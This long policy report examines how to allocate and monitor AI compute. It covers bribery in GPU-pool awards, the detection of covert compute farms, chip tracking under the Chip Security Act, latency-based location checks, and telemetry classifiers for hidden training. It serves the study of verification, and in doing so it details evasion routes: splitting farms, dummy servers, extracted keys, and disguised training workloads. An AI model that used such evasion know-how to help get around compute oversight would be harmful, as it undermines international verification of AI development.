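Publishing each award, with the recipient, compute hours and price, lets losing applicants check the winners, and these applicants know the field and have a motive to look. If a month-old company with no staff beats a well-known laboratory, someone will probably ask why. Publication works less well if the real beneficiary hides behind a respectable applicant. It is also harder for export licences, because an honest applicant may not want competitors to know its customers.

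Computer use is easier to audit than most public services because the software that schedules jobs can record how many hours each account uses. In the example with theft, the records would include 100,000 hours for which the pool received no fee. If the recipient uses hardly any of the hours, the award may have been a favour, and if unfamiliar accounts use them, the recipient may have resold them. There can also be innocent explanations, such as a stalled research project or a student leaving. These checks fail if the corrupt official can edit the records, so someone else should keep a copy. The records also don't identify the purpose of the work, which was the difficulty in Sweden.

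Random audits make it harder for an official to know which awards are safe to sell. Suppose auditors examine one award in ten and recognise half of the sold awards they examine. The official in the example then has a 5% chance of discovery and an expected loss of $50,000, so a $90,000 bribe is still worth taking. If the auditors examine one award in five, the expected loss rises to $100,000, which is more than the bribe.

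There is good evidence from outside computing that audits reduce corruption. In an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by about eight percentage points, though a good deal of money still disappeared. Engineers had to dig up samples of the roads to estimate what they should have cost, whereas an auditor of compute could start with the machine's own records.

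Moving officials to new posts every few years gives them less time to build trust with people who might bribe them. The Haidian court's paper recommends this for internet companies. But few people can judge whether a project needs a thousand chips, and rotation moves them just as they become good at it. The successor also has the same discretion. After Guizhou's agency changed its head, investigators later pursued both the old head and the new one.

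Asset declarations can reveal the proceeds of bribery even if the awards look normal. An official on an ordinary salary who took ten bribes of $90,000 each would find it hard to explain a $900,000 flat. But he could avoid detection by putting the flat in a relative's name, or by asking for a well-paid job after he retires instead of cash. Declarations also take some privacy from honest officials. Anonymous tips exposed many of the Haidian cases, and rewards for informants might produce more tips.

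### Auctions and lotteries

An auction removes the gain that makes a bribe worth paying. If companies bid for the 100,000 hours, the price should rise to about $400,000, which earns the state $360,000 more and leaves the winner no discount to share with an official. The official can still cheat by leaking rival bids or writing entry conditions that only one company meets, so auctions also need auditing.

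This approach hurts poorer users. A university group with $40,000 to spend would lose every time, however good its project. The state could use the extra revenue to give such groups grants, but somebody would have to choose who gets them, and applicants would have a reason to bribe that person too.

Auctions are also a bad way to award export licences or banned chips, because the highest bidder may be the customer the rules are meant to exclude. Similarly, a developer should not be able to get permission for an unsafe building by outbidding others. Governments have to keep some discretion over these decisions and supervise the people who use it.

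A lottery keeps the discount but takes away the official's power to assign it. Every applicant has the same chance, which helps poor applicants but also weak projects. With 100 applicants and ten awards, each entry is worth $36,000 on average, so a company would gain by inventing extra applicants for less than that. Relay operators already do something similar to collect free credits. The organisers would need to check identities and stop winners from reselling their hours. The public should also be able to check the draw, as entrants already can in the relay directory's lottery for API keys.

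Reviewers could first reject weak projects and then hold a draw among the rest. If one in five of the remaining applicants wins, a bribe to pass the review gains an applicant only $72,000 on average, so nobody would pay the $90,000 that the official wanted. But good projects would sometimes lose to adequate ones, and a research group that needs a machine for three years can't plan around an annual draw.

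A national GPU pool could reasonably auction the hours meant for companies and award small research grants of compute by a lottery among reviewed applications. A committee would then decide only on the largest and longest projects. Those awards would still be worth a bribe, but there would be few enough for auditors to check every one.

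## Covert compute farms and how they might be found from outside

A developer who can't get a permit, honestly or with a bribe, may build without one. It is unknown whether anyone does this with AI chips on a large scale. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, though governments may come to want them. The evidence on how to find such sites therefore comes from illegal cryptocurrency mining, which is well documented, and from studies of how states could enforce agreements that no state has signed.

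### Unlicensed, undeclared and hidden sites

An unlicensed site lacks a permission it needs but may operate openly. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The extra turbines broke the rules, but the data centre's location was public knowledge.

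An undeclared site is one that its owner has failed to report, perhaps through ignorance, and it is a covert compute farm only if it is deliberately hidden. For example, if a law required owners to report 16 or more H100s, a university laboratory with 20 might never hear of the law. Its site would become a covert compute farm if the staff learned of the law and then told an inspector that the machines were something else.

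Unlicensed, undeclared and hidden compute farms call for different kinds of search. An unlicensed operator may advertise for customers, and many owners of undeclared sites would answer a letter from the regulator. Investigators have to find a hidden site without knowing where it is, while its owner tries to conceal it.

A site is covert if it is hidden from someone entitled to know about it. Ordinary business secrecy doesn't make a site covert, because competitors and journalists have no such right. A military data centre that its own government knows about isn't covert at home, but hiding it from other states would make it covert if a treaty entitled them to be told.

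Few places currently require a licence specifically for AI data centres. In most countries, someone who has the usual building and grid permits and fills a building with lawfully bought chips has no reason to hide it from the authorities. Cryptocurrency mining shows how this can change. The Standard's *Illegal crypto mining drained 1 bn of Malaysian power* reports that Malaysia allows mining but requires operators to register and meet environmental and energy-efficiency rules. DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025) reports that Laos admitted a handful of mining firms to a pilot programme in 2021 and announced in October 2025 that it would end the programme. A firm that kept mining after the programme ended could become unlicensed even if its operation stayed the same.

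### How small a farm would matter

Several proposed AI agreements would require chips to be declared. Scher and colleagues propose the strictest threshold, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

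Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in other proposals, some of which limit a cluster's speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10¹⁷ operations per second and forbid clusters above 10¹⁹. At the H100's peak 8-bit rate of about 2 × 10¹⁵, these limits correspond to about 50 and 5,000 chips. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher, at about 500 and 50,000 chips. Both proposals would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

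These limits determine which farms are worth finding. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, half its peak rate, a farm of N chips completes a training run of T operations in T ÷ (N × 10¹⁵) seconds. The table ignores the practical difficulties of training on very few or very many chips.

| Farm size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
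| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 4 months | About 300 years |
| 16 | 2 years | About 2,000 years |

Inspectors would mainly have to worry about farms with tens of thousands of chips under the looser limit, but under the stricter one, a farm of 100 chips could break the agreement in a few months.

The size at which a covert compute farm matters also shrinks over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,000 in just over two years and 100 in just over four. This is one reason they want to restrict research on AI methods as well as chips.

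### Illegal mining in Malaysia and Thailand

Malaysia has a long official record of hidden computing sites. Malay Mail (2025), citing a ministry's reply to parliament, reports that the national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, uncovered 13,827 premises using power illegally to mine cryptocurrency between 2020 and August 2025 and lost 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion). Some reports call these only suspected sites. Authorities have also seized more than 75,000 mining machines and arrested 629 people since 2022, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026).

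Most of these farms were probably small. The average loss was about $80,000 per site. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy about 90 kilowatts (kW) of continuous power for a year, close to what 100 H100-equivalents need. The ministry's figures don't show how long the farms ran, so they may have been larger and run for less time. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that police seized 71 machines from four premises in Johor in July 2026 and arrested a manager and two technicians. The group had reportedly been mining for about a month.

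In March 2025, Thailand's Central Investigation Bureau seized dozens of machines from abandoned houses near Bangkok. DW reports that officials estimated the stolen electricity was worth about $327,000.

Small farms can add up to a lot of computing. If each of the 75,000 machines drew 3 kW, which is typical of a bitcoin miner, together they would need 225 MW, as much as a very large data centre. They probably never all ran at once, but a country can have that much hidden equipment without any large hidden site.

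The record also doesn't show what share of the farms the authorities found. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, told DW that the $1 billion loss was probably a lower bound because it covered only premises inspectors had found.

Tenaga Nasional can look for stolen power by comparing the electricity that enters a neighbourhood with the total on its customers' meters. A difference much larger than the normal losses in the wires suggests theft. A deputy minister said that electricity companies can notice unusual consumption across an area, although thieves believe that nobody can detect them if they have no meter (Protos' *Malaysian minister says crypto miners behind $722M electricity theft*). The Star's *Billions lost to Bitcoin farms* (2025) describes a pilot project to put meters on local transformers, the installation of smart meters in homes and businesses,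 and a database of the owners and tenants of suspicious premises. The company also encourages tip-offs, and it raids sites with the police and other agencies.

### Why an AI farm could pay its electricity bill

Comparing meters works because the miners steal electricity. Mining rewards halved in 2024, and Azzuhri says that mining after such a cut "only makes sense if your power is extremely cheap or stolen".

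Electricity matters much less to the owner of AI chips. At the 2025 price, 100 H100s cost about $3.1 million. Running them for a year at 100 kW and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $88,000, less than 3% of the price of the chips, so stealing the electricity isn't worth the risk of losing them. If the owner pays the bill, the meter readings match and Malaysia's main technical method doesn't detect the farm.

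In other ways an AI farm is harder to hide than a mining farm. The chips come from a few manufacturers that keep sales records, and they are valuable enough for investigators to trace. Mining machines work independently, so they can run in an abandoned house with an ordinary internet connection, but chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly over fast, specialised links. Operators therefore pack them closely, which concentrates the heat and requires much better cooling. A large site also needs skilled staff to maintain the network and cooling, and any of them might talk. These differences are smaller for a farm of 100 chips, which might not need many more people than the ring in Johor.

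Who owns the farm could matter more than any of this. The Malaysian miners were hiding from their own state, which could check electricity records and send the police. If a state hides a farm to break a treaty, its electricity company and police will probably help hide it.

### The case that a large farm can't stay hidden

There is a fairly persuasive argument that hidden farms are not much of a problem. A farm large enough to matter needs many chips, and the chips need power. Using that power produces heat and usually leaves records. These signs are noticeably different from an ordinary building's, and someone is looking for them. If every step is true, anyone who builds a dangerous farm will be caught.

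The first step depends on the agreement, since "many chips" could mean 50,000 or 17. The second follows from physics and holds at every size. At roughly 1 kW per H100-equivalent, a farm of 100,000 needs about 100 MW, one of 10,000 needs 10 MW, one of 1,000 needs 1 MW, and one of 100 needs 100 kW.

Almost all the power a compute farm uses turns into heat, which must be removed from the building. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a farm of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres. It would produce about 5 kW of heat per square metre, roughly five times the intensity of full sunshine, so the owner has to install large cooling equipment, usually outdoors. Utility records are a less reliable sign of a farm than heat, because a utility has no records for a site that generates its own power.

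The argument begins to fail at the fourth step, because smaller farms look more like other buildings. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of undisguised sites.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible outside | What else has similar equipment | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Other large data centres, heavy industry | Yes |
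| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Mostly much larger buildings | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much less reliably |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings | No distinctive sign |

The smallest farm fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10,000-chip farm is the most interesting case because few buildings of its size have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. But the country has nearly six million commercial buildings, most of them small, so that 3% amounts to well over 100,000 buildings, far too many to investigate. Investigators would have to look specifically for the tall, ground-level arrays of cooling towers that a 10 MW site needs, rather than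 the small units found on office roofs.

### What satellites and aircraft can see

A satellite can photograph a site without anyone's permission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' report, images at 50-centimetre resolution show the main features of a large data centre. These include a big, pale, flat-roofed hall, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with large round fans. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

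Construction is the easiest stage to see. Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman on 15 October 2024. A free satellite image from the day before, with a resolution of only ten metres, already showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but later images suggest that they were only nearing completion in August. Satellite images can therefore expose a false statement about a known site, but they are less useful for finding an unknown one. In May 2024 the Ajman plot contained a few storage units and two fenced yards, which would have given outsiders little reason to examine it. A farm in an existing building may not require any such visible construction.

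The Federation's report concludes that this kind of imagery is poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Cost is part of the reason. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so a single pass over Malaysia's 330,000 square kilometres would cost about $5 million at the lowest price, and more for sharper images. Governments with their own satellites have alternatives to buying these images.

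Satellites can also measure heat, but small farms are hard to pick out. Thermal images from American Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres across. A 10 MW farm's heat, spread over one pixel, is 1,000 watts per square metre, similar to full sunshine. A 1 MW farm adds 100 watts per square metre and a 100 kW farm only 10, which is easily lost among the differences between roofs. The satellite detects even less because much of the heat leaves as warm air or water vapour. Sharper sensors would do better, but hospitals and cold stores also give off heat.

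Aircraft and drones get closer and can photograph a site from the side. A commissioned flight over the Memphis site revealed the turbines there. But aircraft can photograph only the outside of a building, and they need access to the airspace, which a state with a hidden farm can refuse.

Other methods are better for confirming a suspected site than for finding one. Sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling machinery, even underground, but someone has to place them near a building already under suspicion. Intercepted internet traffic may reveal little, because the heaviest communication in a training run is between chips inside the site.

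### Clymer's classifier and Epoch AI's catalogue

The estimate that satellites can find farms above 10 MW comes mainly from one test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program in 2025 that detects whether a satellite image shows a data centre. It found every site above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW (Koopmanschap and Barten).

Four sites are too few to show that small farms are undetectable. A program that found half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also contained no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true detection limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the sites in such a sample are ordinary data centres, and a disguised one would be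 harder to recognise.

Epoch AI's researchers find large AI data centres for their catalogue through news, rumours and existing databases, then check permits, company documents and satellite images. They estimate a site's power by counting the fans on its cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The true cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate, depending on fan speed.

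In November 2025, the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue held about 15% of all the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered. The other 85% was not necessarily hidden, because the catalogue then covered little more than a dozen sites and its compilers were looking for the largest ones. It now covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing capacity, so its share is probably much higher, although manufacturers have also delivered many more chips.

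The catalogue shows that a small team can find very large sites whose owners mostly aren't hiding them. It offers little evidence about whether farms near the 10 MW limit can be found, since its sites average nearly 160 MW. Epoch AI warns that some data centres may be too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

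### Reading the electricity records

A utility can search its records for customers who use a lot of power at a nearly constant rate. A data centre runs around the clock, unlike an office, which uses much less power at night. This method needs the utility's cooperation, and usually the government's as well.

Few enough customers use 10 MW or more that officials could check them all. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated with 70% confidence that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. They thought this was probably an undercount, and companies have built many more since. Aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and lawful cryptocurrency miners also use power steadily. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The records alone can't distinguish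 these customers from AI farms, but an official could phone or visit every one.

There are many more data centres at smaller sizes. Pilz and Heim estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between 1,325 and 30,000 use more than 1 MW, but the lower figure should be 335, because they took it from the top of the range for 10 MW sites. A 0.1 MW farm uses about as much power as a mid-sized business with refrigerators or telecoms equipment, and the United States has millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

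An AI farm's power use may also be less steady than this method assumes. Epoch AI says AI data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

| Method | Who has to cooperate | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nobody | Sites above about 10 MW, especially during construction | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
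| Aerial photographs | Whoever controls the airspace | Checking a site already under suspicion | A hostile state can refuse access |
| Electricity records | The utility, and usually its government | Large customers on a public grid | Many businesses use power steadily; no records if the site makes its own |

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining images with electricity records, because a farm that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of power. This is good advice for finding undeclared farms. Deliberately hidden farms are harder to find, because a state that disguises a building can also withhold the electricity records, so that both methods fail.

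The last step of the argument, that someone is looking, is only partly true today. Electricity companies look for theft, Epoch AI looks for very large data centres, and intelligence agencies don't publish what they look for. Most regulators have no reason to search for AI farms until a law requires owners to declare them.

### Fifty farms among a million customers

A search of small customers for hidden AI farms would produce mostly false alarms, even with a very good test. Suppose a utility has a million business customers and 50 of them are hidden AI farms. A program examines the electricity records and flags 95% of the farms, but also 1% of the other customers. It would flag about 48 farms and about 10,000 customers that are not farms.

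The program flags 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 farms, or about 48. It also flags 999,950 × 0.01, or about 10,000, innocent customers. The chance that a flagged customer is a farm is

47.5 ÷ (47.5 + 9,999.5) ≈ 0.5%

or about one in 210. The test is right about 99% of customers and still wrong about nearly everyone it flags, because farms are so rare. To make a flag as likely to be right as wrong, the program would have to accuse no more than one innocent customer in about 21,000.

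Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on who has to check them. If a visit costs $500, checking everyone would cost about $5 million, or a little over $100,000 for each farm found. A government could afford that within its own borders. Malaysia's electricity company caught nearly 14,000 premises in less than six years, and it presumably visited others where it found nothing. The visits would be a nuisance for 10,000 honest businesses, however, and no government is likely to let a rival state's inspectors into 10,000 buildings because of a statistical test.

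A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave 45 farms and 100 innocent customers, so nearly a third of the remaining suspects would be farms. But an electricity test and a satellite test could both wrongly flag a cold store, which uses power day and night and has large cooling units on its roof. If the second test wrongly flagged 20% of the innocent customers flagged by the first, about 2,000 innocent customers would remain, and only 2% of the suspects would be farms.

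Large farms are easier to find partly because there are fewer candidates. Suppose there are 1,000 sites above 10 MW and five are hidden farms. A test that catches nearly every farm and wrongly flags 1% of other sites would flag about five farms and ten innocent sites, and inspectors could visit all fifteen in a month. Lowering the size threshold brings in smaller farms, which are harder to recognise, and raises the number of innocent customers from about a thousand to a million.

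The 95% in these examples is also a generous assumption. Any real test would have to be trained on known sites, most of which belong to owners who weren't hiding them. Its success rate would probably be lower against owners who had planned for it, and nobody could measure that rate without first finding the farms the test had missed.

### Many small farms instead of a large one

A developer who needs 100,000 chips may not have to put them in one building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Capping the size of each site would then do little to limit the whole project, and inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats large, decentralised collections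 of chips and hidden data centres as parts of the same problem.

Splitting a project has costs. Data moves more slowly between distant sites than within one building, which can waste some of the chips' time, although researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If each of n sites has an independent chance q of being found in a year, the chance that inspectors find at least one is

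1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a developer splits 100,000 chips evenly across 100 sites and each site has a 2% chance of being found, the chance that at least one is found is 87%. Finding one site could also lead investigators to the others through a shared supplier or owner. But if the chance per site is only 0.1%, the chance of finding at least one is less than 10%. Splitting the project helps the developer if small sites are far harder to find than large ones, and the evidence on cooling and electricity suggests that they are.

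### How large could a hidden farm be?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can fully rule out hidden farms of 10,000 to 100,000. They also put a rough upper limit of about a million chips on the largest hidden farm. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips it counts worldwide, and Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the other 4.5 million. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, perhaps including many smuggled chips.

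This limit isn't very reassuring, because a million chips would be enough to break any of the proposed agreements many times over. It also assumes that known owners hide nothing, so the real number could be higher. A list of owners doesn't show where the chips are, and a large company or a government could have bought its chips openly and still keep some of them in a secret building.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as thresholds drop, the search for hidden sites will fail before the other parts of an agreement. But they point out that the search would mainly be needed at the start. If every new chip went straight from the factory to a monitored site, the hidden stock could not grow, and it would gradually wear out and fall behind newer chips. The authorities would still have to find the chips hidden before the agreement began, and each year of delay adds to the number already in private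 hands.

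## Tracking chips and what runs on them

A farm of 100 AI chips looks like any other small business from outside, but its chips come from one of very few factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the advanced AI chips sold outside China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking the chips rather than relying on searches for buildings, especially since a developer could split a project among many sites. Inspectors would still monitor data centres, mainly to make sure that the chips counted there do not leave.

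### From the factory to the scrapyard

A tracking system needs a record each time a chip changes hands. Companies already keep the first few records for their own purposes.

| Step | Record | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Number of working chips delivered to the designer | Rarely, but the factory doesn't know who will use them |
| Server maker | Serial numbers of chips and servers, invoices | The customer may be a front, or staff may help the buyer |
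| First buyer | Export papers, declared address, warranty | The address may be false, or true only for a week |
| Reseller | A private invoice, if any | Nobody has to tell the manufacturer |
| Scrap | A recycler's certificate | The owner may write off a working chip and sell it |

Nvidia once said of second-hand Jetsons, its small computers for robots and similar devices, that it "cannot track products after they are sold", according to HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*. The statement applies less well to large servers, since Nvidia's staff were able to visit Megaspeed's sites and catalogue the machines there.

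A government register could cover the later steps by recording every chip's serial number, location and current user. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would allow one. Under the version in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, the Commerce Department may choose whether to keep the register, and may demand the necessary information from anyone involved in making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. The register could still contain false entries. If a front company falsely reports that its servers are in a rented hall in Malaysia, the register will list them there until somebody checks.

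### Why a matching label proves little

In an end-use check, an official or the seller's staff visit the declared address to confirm that the goods are there and the buyer is using them as promised. These visits are rare. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as so limited that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible.

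The simplest check is to compare the serial numbers on the machines' labels with those on the invoice. Machines can pass this check even after they have been removed, because someone can put their labels on other boxes. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the conspirators filled the racks with dummy machines. In a better check, the inspector chooses some machines, starts them, reads the serial numbers stored in the chips and runs a short calculation that only a real chip could finish in time.

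The inspector doesn't have to test many. If a share f of the servers are dummies and the inspector tests n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one dummy is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If half the servers are dummies, testing five gives a 97% chance of finding at least one dummy. If only a tenth are, it takes about 30 tests to reach 96%. The inspector has to choose which servers to test, though, and testing interrupts any work the servers are doing for honest customers.

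Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The criticism is fair, but Commerce could address it in its regulations without changing the bill. Even a surprise audit would show only where the machines were that day.

### Measuring distance by delay

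Location verification checks where a chip is remotely, without a visit. The chip holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Only a holder of the key can produce the signed reply, and nobody can prepare it in advance because the number is new each time.

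Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometres is

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100 × t

where t is the round trip in milliseconds. A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km. Slow equipment, a crowded network or a roundabout cable can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer, since no signal in the fibre can travel faster than light does there. (Radio and laser signals through air or space travel about half as fast again, so a cautious regulator would allow 1,500 km.)

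Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, and a server in Singapore gets an answer from one of them in 2 milliseconds. The chip is within 200 km, or 300 km by the cautious rule. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 km away, so a fast answer like this is close to proof that the chip is where it should be. If the answer takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hainan, or in Johor on a bad connection, so a slow answer proves nothing but is a reason to look further.

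The method needs servers in the right places. Tim Fist, one of the researchers behind the CNAS smuggling estimate, says it can identify which country a chip is in, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. Ruling out China is easier for a chip in Malaysia than for one in northern Vietnam. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer within about 1.4 milliseconds, and the chip may take much of that time to sign it. Using several servers helps because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

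A good answer also doesn't show who is using the chip or for what, so the result would be the same if a Chinese company were renting it remotely. It shows only that the key is nearby. Anyone who extracted the key could use another machine to answer from an approved place while the chip was elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting the key as the main security problem.

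A chip's failure to answer a check is also ambiguous. The replicas in the Supermicro indictment could not have answered, and at Megaspeed the check could have identified, by serial number, the chips behind a gap of some 50,000. But lawful chips also fail to respond when they are in a warehouse, under repair or on an isolated network. If 1% of a million lawful chips were offline on a given day, 10,000 chips would need an explanation. Huizenga's text lets Commerce require a report when a check fails, but only after allowing reasonable time for repairs.

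### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, originally wanted both tracking and a rule to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

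On 9 December 2026 the bill was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The law did not yet require location checks, but a requirement was close. The same package included the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

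The bill has become weaker through redrafting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July redraft, moved the first deadline from 180 days to one year but still required mechanisms "that implement location verification". In Huizenga's June 2026 text, a signal to a trusted server is only one of several options. Others include an on-site audit and a certificate from a reliable company, normally an American one, that it has kept continuous control of the chips through repair and disposal. Commerce may choose different options for different regions and companies, so the act could take effect without requiring any chip to report its location.

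This flexibility has some merit, because an American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Japan is unlikely to smuggle chips, and a certificate from it costs little. But Commerce may accept certificates where it needs signals, because certificates cause fewer complaints.

If the June timetable survives and the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026, Commerce will have until late September 2027 to propose regulations and until the end of that year to finalize them. It could later require stronger mechanisms, but it would have until the end of 2030 to complete the first review and act on it.

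### Nvidia's software and the objections to a mandate

Nvidia's public position has shifted. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" that its AI chips were being smuggled to China (The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*). When he appeared before the Senate in December 2026, he could no longer maintain that claim. In December 2025 Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, though a customer who has smuggled the chips has no reason to use it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Nvidia confirmed the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

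Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2 December 2026) reported that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers. This would be a big change, though the report comes from a minor technology site. A contract also binds only the customer who signs it, and smuggled chips typically pass through several more parties.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says the Nvidia representatives who worked with him on the technical questions told him privately, but never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The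 Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that Nvidia has called software location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that working prototypes run on H100s. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) also cites a demonstration on H100s.

Both sides could be right, because a prototype on a willing owner's machine shows that the timing works but not that the check holds up against an owner who tries to defeat it. Trade associations want proof at "a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Action Fund replies that nobody can get that proof without deploying the checks, which is a good argument for starting with a few high-risk countries.

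The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might learn where sensitive machines are, or even disable them, because American government and military customers use the same chips. The risk of disabling was more serious when the Senate's version directed officials to study ways to modify the functions of chips after sale. Huizenga's text no longer does this, and nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a hardware change, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. But a manufacturer might well install the same software everywhere, so the risk of revealing locations remains. A timing check can limit that risk by revealing only a distance, and the Action Fund notes that chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use.

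China has objected on similar grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any. The bill's limits do little to reassure Chinese buyers, since a foreign government could change them. If such fears pushed lawful customers towards untracked chips from other countries, Nvidia would lose sales and Washington could no longer track their computing. Huizenga's text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness, but only after it has tried its other export powers.

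### Can a chip's activity reveal AI training?

A chip can be in the right country and still do forbidden work. Its power use and activity may reveal what kind of work it is doing, even to someone who can't read the data it is processing.

To train a model, a chip first runs it on some text and then works backwards through the model to calculate how each internal number should change. The second step takes about twice as much calculation as the first, so training takes about three times as much as running the model (inference) on the same text. Training also fills memory and moves data between chips in recognisable patterns over time.

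Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether these differences remain when someone tries to hide them. They read nine standard measurements from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Their data covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as graphics, simulations and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised the work in 421 of the training runs.

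A classifier trained on these readings correctly separated training from everything else 98.2% of the time, using 30 seconds of data. Rahman and Tajdari also tested it on disguises it had not seen, by leaving each of the 20 families of disguises out of its training data in turn. Detection fell below 90% for five families. Four disguises that spread training over several chips were the easiest to detect, at rates of at least 99.6%, because chips that train together have to exchange data in patterns that are hard to hide. This is encouraging, since any large training run needs many chips.

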